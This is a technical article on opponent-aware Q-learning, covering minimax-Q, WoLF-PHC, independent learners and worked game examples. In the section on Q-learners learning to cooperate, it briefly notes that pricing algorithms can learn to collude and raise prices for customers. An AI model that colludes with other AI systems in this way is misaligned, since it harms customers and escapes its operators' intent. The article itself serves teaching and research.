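# Opponent-aware Q-learning from minimax-Q to deep opponent models

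## Q-learning and games with several learners

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a method by which a computer program learns through trial and error how much reward each of its possible actions will bring. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. With enough experience, the agent's estimates are guaranteed to settle on the correct values, provided the rules of the environment stay the same. This condition fails when a second agent is also learning, because the reward for an action then depends on what the second agent does. As that agent's behaviour changes, the first agent's estimates go out of date.

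Opponent-aware Q-learning methods account for other agents when estimating Q-values. "Opponent" here means any other agent whose actions affect the learner's reward, whether it is a partner or a rival.

This work responds to an objection Littman raised in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), that the standard mathematics took a "solipsistic" view in which other agents could only be fixed parts of the environment. When other agents change their behaviour, an agent's expected reward can change even though neither the game nor its own behaviour has. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this as the fundamental difference between single-agent and multi-agent learning. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists it among the challenges of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) and adds that the effect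 grows as agents know less about each other's behaviour.

### Learning in a fixed environment

The standard model of a single learner's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function T(s,a,s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a) that gives the average reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

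The agent tries to maximise its discounted reward, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Littman interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move, so earlier rewards are worth more than later ones.

Q(s,a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The value of a state, V(s), is the largest Q(s,a) available there. The two quantities define each other:

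Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

An agent that knew T and R could solve these equations directly. Q-learning needs neither. After each step the agent has observed a state s, its own action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and it shifts one stored estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the stored value. If the stored value is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the bracket comes to 5.5 and the stored value rises to 2.35.

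Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The proof treats each experience as a card in a deck, recording the state, action, reward and next state. Drawing cards by certain rules gives an artificial decision process whose optimal values are exactly the current Q-values. As the deck grows, the artificial process approaches the real one. This works only if old cards remain fair samples of the current environment, and they do not if an opponent has changed its habits since they were recorded.

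### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

Game theory provides a way to model the missing second agent. In its simplest model, the matrix game, two players choose actions at the same time, and a table gives the reward for each combination. Rock-paper-scissors has this table of rewards for the learner. The opponent receives the negative of each entry, so the game is zero-sum.

| Learner's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
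|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A mixed strategy picks actions at random with set probabilities. A best response is the strategy that earns the most on average against a given opponent strategy. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 0.25 a round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so the best response is always to play paper.

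A learner that always plays paper loses to scissors, and an opponent can exploit any other uneven strategy too, even a random one. If the learner plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and x, an opponent earns r − x on average by always playing paper, x − p by always playing rock, and p − r by always playing scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent has a winning reply. All three are zero only when r, p and x are each one third.

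In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose evenly among the three moves, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may choose their actions at random. A game can have several equilibria, which matters most when the players are partners. If two agents each earn 10 for picking the same one of two meeting places and nothing otherwise, meeting at either place is an equilibrium.

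Every MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and ordinary Q-learning looks for a policy of that kind. Littman points out that in a game with simultaneous moves, every optimal policy may have to mix actions at random, because the agent does not know its opponent's current move and must avoid being second-guessed. Games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, do not have this problem.

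A Markov game, or stochastic game, combines MDPs and matrix games. It has states, like an MDP, but each agent has its own action set and reward function, and the next state depends on every agent's action. With one opponent, whose action is o, the transition function is T(s,a,o,s′) and the learner's reward is R(s,a,o). If the opponent has only one possible action, the Markov game reduces to an MDP. A Markov game with only one state is a repeated matrix game.

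### When the opponent stands still

A stationary opponent always chooses with the same probabilities in the same state. Write p(o|s) for the probability that it takes action o in state s. The learner can then average the opponent out of the game:

T(s,a,s′) = Σ_o p(o|s) T(s,a,o,s′)

R(s,a) = Σ_o p(o|s) R(s,a,o)

The left-hand sides are the transition and reward functions of an ordinary MDP, in which the opponent's actions are one more source of randomness.

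Two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. The learner can go or wait. If it goes and the other robot yields, it gets through and earns 10. If both go, they collide and it loses 5. If it waits, it earns 2 whatever the other does. Each outcome ends the encounter. Against a robot that yields 80% of the time, going carries a fixed 20% chance of collision and earns 7 on average. Q-learning will find this value without modeling the other robot, and the convergence guarantee of Watkins and Dayan applies. The guarantee also covers an opponent with a fixed rule and a short memory, such as one that copies the learner's last move, once the state includes that move.

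*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses the same reduction in an algorithm for several learners, in games where each player's actions affect only that player's own state. Each player repeatedly improves its policy in the MDP that the others' current policies create. If every policy is optimal in its own MDP, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

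A learner can run the ordinary update even when the opponent is not stationary. In this approach, usually called independent Q-learning, the agent stores Q(s,a) and treats the opponent as part of the environment. It is widely used in practice, according to *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025). But if the robot at the doorway starts to yield only 30% of the time, the average reward for going drops from 7 to −0.5. The building's layout and the collision penalty are the same as before, and only p(o|s) has changed, but that changes the learner's MDP.

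Opponents may change for their own reasons or because of the learner. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which is about AI systems that act among people, institutions and other algorithms, uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" only for the second case. It argues that the harder a system exploits a pattern in others' past behaviour, the sooner they abandon the pattern. The paper player above is a small example, since its success against a rock-heavy opponent gives that opponent a reason to switch.

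### Two meanings of speed

A method can "adapt fast" in two senses. Learning speed is how soon an untrained learner plays well. Tracking speed is how many steps a trained learner needs to respond after the opponent changes its behaviour.

Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set pairs of algorithms against each other for 100,000 games of a soccer-like game on a hexagonal grid and repeated each pairing 20 times. They used wins in the first 50,000 games to measure learning speed and wins in the rest to measure final ability. Since both players kept learning throughout, the later games probably also reward adapting to changes in the opponent. The design does not isolate that ability, because no trained player faces a sudden change at a time known to the experimenters.

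The two speeds can conflict, as the choice of learning rate shows. Suppose the doorway robot has learned that going is worth 7 when the other robot drops from yielding 80% of the time to 30%. The learner should start to wait once its estimate for going falls below 2. With α fixed at 0.1, the expected estimate gets there after 11 more attempts, and with α at 0.01 it takes 110. A learner with 1,000 past attempts that weights all its experience equally, using the 1, 1/2, 1/3 schedule that satisfies the convergence theorem, needs more than 2,000 further attempts. But a larger fixed rate makes the estimate noisier. While the other robot still yields 80% of the time, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value of 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 at a rate of 0.1 and about 0.4 at 0.01. Uther and Veloso kept their rate fixed, giving up the convergence guarantee, so that their players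 could keep learning against opponents that were also learning.

Once the learner has switched to waiting, it takes even longer to switch back, because it updates its estimate for going only when it goes. If it picks at random between its two actions 5% of the time, the rate Uther and Veloso used, it tries the doorway in about one encounter out of 40. If the other robot returns to yielding 80% of the time, the learner needs about four attempts at α = 0.1 to switch back to going, which takes about 160 encounters.

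A learner that can see the other robot's moves can avoid this problem by storing a joint-action value Q(s,a,o), the value of taking action a in state s when the opponent takes action o. At the doorway, the values are 10 for going when the other robot yields, −5 for going when it goes, and 2 for waiting in either case. These values stay the same when the other robot changes its habits. To choose an action, the learner then needs only an opponent model, its estimate of p(o|s). It should go whenever it estimates that the other robot's chance of yielding is above 7/15, or about 47%. It can update that estimate in every encounter, even when it waits.

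A joint-action learner learns more slowly than an independent learner because it has more values to estimate. If both players have five actions, it must estimate 25 values per state instead of five, and some of those depend on moves the opponent may rarely make.

### What is the next state worth?

The doorway is an easy case because every encounter ends on the spot. In a longer game the joint-action update reads

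Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

When the agent applies the update, it knows the opponent's move o in state s, but the opponent has not yet chosen its move in the next state s′. Ordinary Q-learning sets V(s′) to the largest entry for s′. With an opponent, the largest entry depends on that future move.

Suppose the learner is one step short of the doorway, with γ = 0.9 and no reward for the step itself. If it assumes the other robot will cooperate, the doorway is worth 10 and the step towards it 9. If it expects the other robot to yield 80% of the time, as it has so far, the doorway is worth 7 and the step 6.3. If it assumes the worst, as Littman's minimax-Q does, they are worth 2 and 1.8. A detour worth 5 is better than the step only under the third assumption, although the learner has the same experience and the same table of joint-action values in all three cases. Every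 method that stores Q(s,a,o) therefore needs a rule for valuing the next state when the opponent's move there is unknown, or it cannot learn anything beyond the current move.

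## Treating the opponent as part of the environment

Independent Q-learning values the next state as ordinary Q-learning does, by taking the maximum Q-value over the agent's own actions. Those Q-values already average over the opponent's usual behavior in that state.

Leaving out the opponent's moves also keeps the table small. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Seven independent learners together store 42 values per state, while a table of joint actions stores 6⁷, or 279,936. Claus and Boutilier distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners in 1998, and only joint-action learners need to observe what the others do. Matignon and colleagues, who work on robots, consider this requirement a serious obstacle because recognising another machine's action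 from sensor data is often hard.

### A best response, but a predictable one

Against a stationary opponent, independent Q-learning finds a best response. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, calls a learner with this property "rational". He calls a learner "convergent" if its own policy is sure to settle when the other players are learning too. Q-learning is rational but not convergent. If the policies of rational players do all settle, each is a best response to the others, so the players have reached a Nash equilibrium.

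Apart from occasional random exploration, a Q-learner always takes the action with the highest stored value. An opponent can exploit this in rock-paper-scissors and, as Bowling notes, in the small soccer game that Littman used to test minimax-Q. Tesauro (2003), in *Hyper-Q Learning of Mixed Strategies in Multi-Player Normal Form Games*, expects that games will in general need new algorithms, but grants that ordinary Q-learning sometimes gives good results.

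Two independent learners can also both stop improving while better replies are still available. Suppose that both robots at the doorway are now learners, with starting estimates of zero and a learning rate of 0.1, and that both go at their first encounter. They collide, and each lowers its estimate for going to −0.5. Without exploration, both then wait at every later encounter, earning 2 each time, although either could earn 10 by going while the other waits.

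With the 5% exploration rate used earlier, each robot tries the doorway about once in 40 encounters. After three successful tries, its estimate for going has risen from −0.5 to 2.35, which is above the 2 it gets for waiting. One robot then goes, the other waits, and neither can gain by changing alone. Reaching this point takes roughly 120 encounters. If the exploration rate or the learning rate shrinks too early, both robots keep waiting.

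Exploration by one agent is noise for all the others. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 30% for seven agents with ε = 0.05. Matignon and colleagues point out that when an independent learner's reward suddenly drops, it cannot distinguish between a partner exploring, a partner having changed its policy, and randomness in the game.

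### Cycling, and the mixed strategy it produces

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose evenly at random, which no greedy policy can do. Two Q-learners instead cycle through the four combinations. While both show heads, the player who wants a mismatch keeps losing, so its value for heads falls below its value for tails. After it switches to tails, the other player starts losing, and its value for heads falls in the same way.

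Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, analysed where such cycles lead. Their learners are ε-greedy, meaning they choose a random action a small fraction ε of the time. The analysis covers all two-player, two-action games, assumes infinitely small learning steps, and gives the players no memory of earlier rounds.

The cycle in matching pennies shrinks because exploration brings the values of the two actions slightly closer together on each loop, until they are nearly tied and the greedy action switches constantly. How often the learner then plays each action depends on how fast that action's value falls when it is used. If one action's value falls three times as fast as the other's, the learner plays the slower-falling action three quarters of the time, and the two values fall at the same rate. In matching pennies, the resulting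 proportions match the equilibrium.

The best argument that independent Q-learning can cope without mixed strategies is that its preferred move changes as it learns, which can produce a mixture of moves over time. But this mixture lasts only while the learner keeps updating. Freezing the table leaves a single fixed move in each state. Even when the overall proportions are right, an opponent that knew the table could predict most individual moves. Results can therefore depend on whether learning continues during testing. Littman froze the trained policies before testing them in his soccer experiments, which exposes this weakness, whereas Uther and Veloso let both players keep learning to the end.

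In other games the cycles never die out. According to Wunder and colleagues, this depends on whether some non-equilibrium outcome would give both players a higher reward than the equilibrium does (or than the lowest-reward equilibrium, if there are several).

| Equilibria of the game | Could both do better? | Example | Two ε-greedy Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, mixed | No | Matching pennies | Approach the equilibrium |
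| One, mixed | Yes | Spoiled Child | Cycle forever |
| Two without randomising, one mixed | No | Bach or Stravinsky | Settle on one of the unmixed equilibria |
| Two without randomising, one mixed | Yes | Chicken | Settle or cycle, depending on starting values |
| One, with a dominant action | No | Deadlock | Settle on the equilibrium |
| One, with a dominant action | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | Settle or cycle, depending on starting values |

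A dominant action gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, that action is to defect. With the payoffs Wunder and colleagues used, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who always choose their best response end up defecting and getting 1 each, but the Q-learners averaged about 2.75 and 2.45.

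The learners cooperated because their estimates were out of date. While both cooperate, each tries defection only rarely, so its estimate for defecting rises slowly. Eventually one learner switches and exploits the other, whose values fall until it defects as well. The first learner's values then fall too, and the pair gradually returns to cooperation. The time spent cooperating is proportional to 1/ε, so learners that explore less cooperate for longer. If the starting values are low, they defect permanently. A learner that tracked its opponent accurately would have defected much sooner, and the pair would have earned less. High rewards in this game are therefore poor evidence of fast adaptation.

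### Q-learners that learn to cooperate

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) added a memory of one round, so that the state is the pair of moves the players made last time. They proved that Q-learners that start by always defecting can move to a policy known as Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

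For example, suppose the payoffs are those above and the discount factor is 0.6. The stored values for defecting and cooperating are 4 and 3 after mutual defection, and 6 and 5 after mutual cooperation. Both players defect repeatedly, and the value of defecting falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. When it drops below 3, they cooperate. After mutual cooperation, defecting still has the higher value (6 against 5), so they alternate between the two outcomes. Alternating is worth only about 4.4 after mutual cooperation, so the value of defecting there falls below 5 and they start to cooperate every round. The value of cooperating then rises towards 7.5, so they continue. A player that defects against Pavlov gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, when both defect, so defecting lowers its discounted return if the discount factor is above 0.5.

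The proof needs starting values within certain ranges, as in this example, and small learning and exploration rates. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, no pair learned to cooperate at an exploration rate of 0.2. The strongest assumption is that both players share one Q-table. Their strategies therefore change at the same moment, and only exploration can lead one to cooperate while the other defects. Bertrand and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which players with separate tables switched between strategies but played Pavlov most of the time. They also trained a neural network version against itself, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

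Economists worry about the same behaviour in pricing software, where cooperation between sellers raises prices for customers. For the study of adaptation, the result shows that two learners can reach a good outcome without modelling each other, but not that either would respond well to a different kind of opponent.

### Two learning rates

An independent learner faces two moving targets. The opponent's choices in the current state change, and so does the value of the states that follow. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, slowed down the second one. Their learner stores a value v(s) separately from Q(s,a), where ordinary Q-learning would just take the maximum. With π(a|s) for the probability that the learner takes action a, the updates are:

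Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + min{1, α/π(a|s)} [ r + γ v(s′) − Q(s,a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − v(s) ]

Because the rate β shrinks faster than α, each state looks to the players like a matrix game whose payoffs barely change, so they have time to learn how to play it. Dividing α by π(a|s) compensates for updating rarely chosen actions less often. The learner picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), so a small temperature τ concentrates play on the best action.

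If both players follow these rules in a zero-sum game, then with probability 1 their value estimates converge to the equilibrium values and the weighted averages of their strategies converge to an equilibrium. If the opponent instead converges to a fixed strategy, the learner approaches a best response to it. Neither player needs to observe the other's moves, or even know that there is another player.

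Exact convergence requires τ to shrink to zero and every state to stay reachable from every other whatever the players do. If τ stays at a small positive number, the values only come close to equilibrium, but any two states need only be connected by some sequence of actions. The players must also know a bound on the rewards.

The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes. The simulations had five states and three actions per player, and the rates after c visits to a state were α = 1/c^0.9 and β = 1/c. After 10,000 visits, α is about 0.00025, only 2.5 times β. Rates this small suit two players slowly approaching an equilibrium, but they would make a trained learner very slow to respond to a sudden change.

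*Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015) gives algorithms that converge to equilibrium in "weakly acyclic" games, which can model cooperative systems where the players' interests largely agree. Sayin and colleagues object that its agents must coordinate to hold their strategies fixed for set periods, which makes each agent's environment temporarily stationary.

### The price of not seeing the opponent

Recent theoretical work quantifies learning speed, usually in terms of the gap, which is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

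*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum matrix games in which the players observe only their own rewards. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee that the strategies the players actually use approach equilibrium faster than about T^(−1/4) over T rounds, if the gap to equilibrium is measured by its root mean square. For the average gap, the limit is T^(−1/3).

The learner gets little information from playing a good opponent. In the paper's example, the learner's best mixture depends on an unknown number in the payoff table. As the opponent approaches its own equilibrium strategy, the learner's two actions become more nearly equal in expected reward, and the learner can infer less about that number from its rewards. A learner that saw the opponent's moves could sort its rewards by pairs of moves and estimate each entry of the table directly, which gives a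 rate of about T^(−1/2). Halving the gap would then take four times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many at T^(−1/4).

*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves the faster rate. With d actions per player, its gap after t rounds is about √(d/t), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm requires both players to see both moves and the common payoff.

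For games with many states, the best rate without observing the opponent used to be much slower. Under an earlier algorithm by Cai and colleagues, halving the gap could take more than 500 times as many rounds. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, improved the rate to T^(−1/4). The method keeps a policy and a value for each state instead of a Q-table and, like the method of Sayin and colleagues, updates the values more slowly than the policies. It holds the values fixed until it has at least one new observation from every state, then moves each value by a limited amount. The guarantee assumes that both players run the algorithm and that, under any pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded.

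These results are the clearest evidence that observing the opponent's moves can speed up learning. But players can reach a rate of T^(−1/2) without seeing each other's moves if only the average of their past strategies needs to approach equilibrium. Also, the rates describe two players who learn together from the start, so they do not show how quickly a trained player would respond to an opponent that changes.

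### WoLF-PHC: learn slowly when winning

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proposed another method that needs no opponent model. Under their principle, "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF), a player should adapt quickly when it is doing badly and cautiously when it is doing unusually well, because it should then expect its opponent to change.

The practical algorithm, WoLF-PHC, builds on policy hill-climbing (PHC). A PHC learner updates Q(s,a) as in Q-learning but also stores a mixed strategy π(s,a). After each step it moves a total probability of up to δ from the other actions to the one with the highest Q-value. If δ is very large, the strategy jumps straight to the best action and PHC becomes ordinary Q-learning.

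WoLF-PHC adds a running average π̄(s,a) of the learner's own past strategies, and two step sizes, δ_w for winning and a larger δ_l for losing. It chooses between them by a comparison:

δ = δ_w if Σ_a π(s,a) Q(s,a) > Σ_a π̄(s,a) Q(s,a), and δ = δ_l otherwise

The learner uses its average strategy in place of the equilibrium, which it does not know. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors it currently plays paper 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, while its long-run average is even. Against the rock-heavy opponent of the earlier example, its current strategy earns 0.10 a round and the even one earns 0, so the learner is winning and, with δ_w = 0.02, raises paper only to 62%. If the opponent now plays scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter each, then once the Q-values have adjusted, the current strategy is worth −0.10 and the even one is still worth 0. The learner is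 now losing and, with δ_l = 0.08, raises rock from 20% to 28% in one step.

Bowling and Veloso proved that the WoLF principle leads to convergence in two-player, two-action games. Their proof concerns an idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which each player knows the payoffs, an equilibrium and the opponent's exact action probabilities. WoLF-PHC needs none of this knowledge, but the evidence for it is experimental.

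In Bowling's tests on rock-paper-scissors, two plain PHC learners circled the equilibrium for a million steps without getting closer, while two WoLF-PHC learners spiralled in towards it. In the soccer game, he trained each player for a million steps, froze its policy, and trained a Q-learning challenger to beat it. An equilibrium policy would win half of these games. Since the policies keep changing during training, he also tested them at intervals over another 250,000 steps and counted only the worst result. Averaged over 50 training runs, WoLF-PHC did better than PHC using either of WoLF-PHC's two step sizes, so the gain came from switching between them. Doubling the training brought WoLF-PHC closer to equilibrium but made almost no difference to PHC.

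WoLF-PHC also came fairly close to equilibrium when its training partner was a plain PHC learner or a Q-learner. But the choice of step sizes can matter. In three-player matching pennies, WoLF-PHC converged when δ_l was three times δ_w but not when δ_l was twice δ_w. Bowling's explanation is that, with a third player, a change of strategy takes longer to affect the player who made it.

These tests measure how close a player gets to equilibrium. Unlike some later and larger comparisons, none of them has a trained player face an opponent that switches strategy at a set moment. A WoLF-PHC learner would probably be slow to react to such a switch, because it uses its stored Q-values to determine whether it is winning, and those still change only at the rate α. After a sudden switch, the learner keeps taking small steps, as if it were winning, until enough bad rewards have lowered the values.

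## Minimax-Q and the assumption of a perfect opponent

Independent learners such as WoLF-PHC ignore the opponent's moves. Minimax-Q, which Littman proposed in 1994, stores a joint-action value for every pair of moves. It values the next state under the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that hurts the learner most, as a perfect opponent would in a zero-sum game.

In his 2019 *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman traced minimax-Q to a video game called "sumo" that his mentor David Ackley had designed. Q-learning could not find a good strategy for the game because a player needs some random behaviour to fool its opponent. Game theory already had a method for calculating how much randomness a player needs, and Littman built it into Q-learning.

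### Finding the safe mix

Uther and Veloso illustrate the calculation with one state where the learner has two actions and the opponent has three moves, here labelled X, Y and Z. The table entries are joint-action values, and the last column gives the lowest value each choice can yield.

| Learner's choice | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
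| Always action 1 | 500 | 150 | 375 | 150 |
| Always action 2 | 175 | 450 | 200 | 175 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.53, action 2 with 0.47 | 346 | 292 | 292 | 292 |

The mix guarantees far more than either action does alone. Let p be the probability of action 1. The learner's expected value is then 175 + 325p against X, 450 − 300p against Y and 200 + 175p against Z. The best p maximizes the smallest of these. Raising p increases the value against Z and lowers it against Y, so the best p is where those two are equal, at 10/19 or about 0.53. The learner then expects 292 against either Y or Z and 346 against X, so a perfect opponent never plays X.

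With more actions, the learner has to solve a linear program, which means maximising a quantity under constraints that are all sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. Here the unknowns are the probabilities π(a) and a guaranteed value v. The program makes v as large as possible while requiring the mix to earn at least v against every opponent move. The result is the value of the state:

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a,o)

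The opponent can make the same calculation from its side. If it plays Y 37% of the time and Z 63%, the learner earns 292 with either action. The two mixes together form a Nash equilibrium.

### The algorithm

Littman's algorithm combines this calculation with the Q-learning update. The numbers below are the ones he used in his experiments.

1. Set every Q(s,a,o) and every V(s) to 1, give all actions equal probability in π(s,a), and set the learning rate α to 1.
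2. In state s, pick an action uniformly at random with probability 0.2. Otherwise pick action a with probability π(s,a).
3. Observe the opponent's move o, the reward r and the next state s′, and update Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].
4. Solve the linear program for state s with the new table, and store the resulting mix as π(s,a).
5. Store the guaranteed value of that mix as V(s).
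6. Multiply α by 0.9999954, so that it falls to 0.01 after a million steps, and return to step 2.

Minimax-Q differs from ordinary Q-learning only in its larger table and in how the learner finds V(s) and its policy. If the next state is the one in the payoff table above, the reward is zero and γ is 0.9, the bracketed term in step 3 is about 263. A learner that expected the most favourable pair of moves in that state would use 450 instead.

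### Why a learning opponent does not break the proof

As in the doorway example, the correct joint-action values stay the same when the opponent changes its habits. Each card in the deck that Watkins and Dayan used in their proof would now also record the opponent's move, so old cards remain fair samples of the game.

Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he later did so with Csaba Szepesvári. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) showed that Q-learning still converges if another rule replaces the maximum over actions, provided that the rule is a "non-expansion", meaning that if no entry in the table changes by more than d, the value of the state does not change by more than d either.

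The maximum has this property, and so does the minimax value. If every payoff changes by at most 10, the payoff that each mixed strategy guarantees changes by at most 10, and so does the best guarantee. Discounting then multiplies any error in the next state's value by γ, so errors shrink as the learner passes values back from state to state. Some natural rules lack this property, including the average that weights each action by exp(Q(s,a)/τ), the weighting Sayin and colleagues used to choose actions.

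The theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, rewards with finite variance, and a discount factor below 1. The learning rates must shrink as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem, but for each combination of state, action and opponent move, so every combination must occur infinitely often. Under these conditions the table converges with probability 1 to the equilibrium values. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) gives a fuller version of the argument.

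The learning rates in Littman's experiments do not satisfy the theorem, which requires their sum to be infinite. His rate shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so its sum is finite, about 217,000. This probably matters little in a run of a million steps, but a learner that kept the schedule forever would eventually stop learning, even if its values were wrong.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a small soccer game. Two players occupy different squares of a 4×5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both players choose to stand still or to move north, south, east or west, and the game carries out their moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A player scores one point by carrying the ball into the correct goal. Both players then return to their starting squares, and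 one of them is given the ball at random.

An attacker facing a defender needs to randomise. If it always tries to go round the same way, a clever defender can block it forever, but if it chooses at random between standing still and stepping sideways, it will eventually find an opening.

There are 20 × 19 ways to place the players and two possible ball holders, which makes 760 states. Minimax-Q needs 25 values for each, or 19,000 in all, and Q-learning needs 3,800. Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. MR is minimax-Q trained against a player that moves at random, and MM is minimax-Q trained against another minimax-Q learner. QR and QQ are the Q-learning equivalents. He then froze the policies and tested them against three kinds of opponent:

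- The random player.
- A hand-built player with simple fixed rules for scoring and blocking.
- A "challenger", which is a Q-learner trained specifically to beat the frozen policy.

Each test lasted 100,000 steps, and every step had a 10% chance of ending the game as a draw, to imitate the discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the share of completed games that each policy won, with the number of completed games in brackets.

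| Opponent | MR | MM | QR | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% (6,500) | 99.3% (7,200) | 99.4% (11,300) | 99.5% (8,600) |
| Hand-built player | 48.1% (4,300) | 53.7% (5,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 76.3% (3,300) |
| The policy's own challenger | 35.0% (4,300) | 37.5% (4,400) | 0.0% (5,500) | 0.0% (1,200) |

QQ did best against the hand-built player and lost every completed game against its challenger. Littman examined QQ's policy and found that its defence happened to be perfect against the hand-built rules, while QR had settled on a strategy that was ill-suited to them. He thought a slightly different hand-built player could have reversed the two results. The second row is therefore weak evidence for comparing the two algorithms, particularly because it shows only one trained policy of each type.

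The third row shows worst-case performance. Since every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence, the challengers could keep both Q-learned policies from winning any games. An equilibrium policy would win half its games against even the strongest challenger. The minimax policies fell short of that, which Littman took as a sign that a million steps had not been enough. Spread evenly, a million steps would give each of the 19,000 entries about 53 updates.

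Freezing the policies favoured minimax-Q, because a frozen Q-learner cannot adapt once the challenger begins to exploit it. In Uther and Veloso's games, where both players kept learning, Q-learning learned much faster than minimax-Q, though minimax-Q eventually nearly caught up.

Littman conceded in 2019 that separating training from testing was awkward, but he still thought it reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good fixed policy, as researchers routinely do in single-agent work. The challenger test is the right one for software that ships with a fixed policy and whose opponents can study it at leisure. It is much less informative about a player that can keep adjusting.

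Frénay and Saerens (2008), in *QL2, a Simple Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, separated the benefit of caution from the benefit of randomising. On a similar 5×4 soccer game, they added a learner that always takes the action with the best worst case, without randomising. In the payoff table above, that would be action 2, which guarantees 175. They trained each learner for a million steps and measured its average result against a reference player trained by minimax-Q, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

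Q-learning scored about −0.2 after training against a random player and about −0.1 after training against another Q-learner. After training against the random player, the cautious learner with single actions scored about −0.08 and minimax-Q about 0, so caution accounted for more of the gain over Q-learning than randomising did. However, the reference player was not trying to exploit its opponents, and a challenger would have exploited the lack of randomness more.

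### The opponent has to cooperate

A Q-learner can make sure that it tries all its actions. A minimax-Q learner needs to see every pair of moves but chooses only its own, so it depends on the opponent to try all of its moves too. In Uther and Veloso's example, a perfect opponent never plays the move X, so the learner would never find out the value of X.

The result then depends on the starting values. Uther and Veloso started their tables at zero. With zeros in the column for X, every mix has a worst case of zero, so the learner values the whole state at zero even after learning the other four entries exactly. Early in training this affects nearly every state. A learner that scores a goal by luck cannot raise the value of the state it scored from until it has seen the opponent try every move there and fail to stop it.

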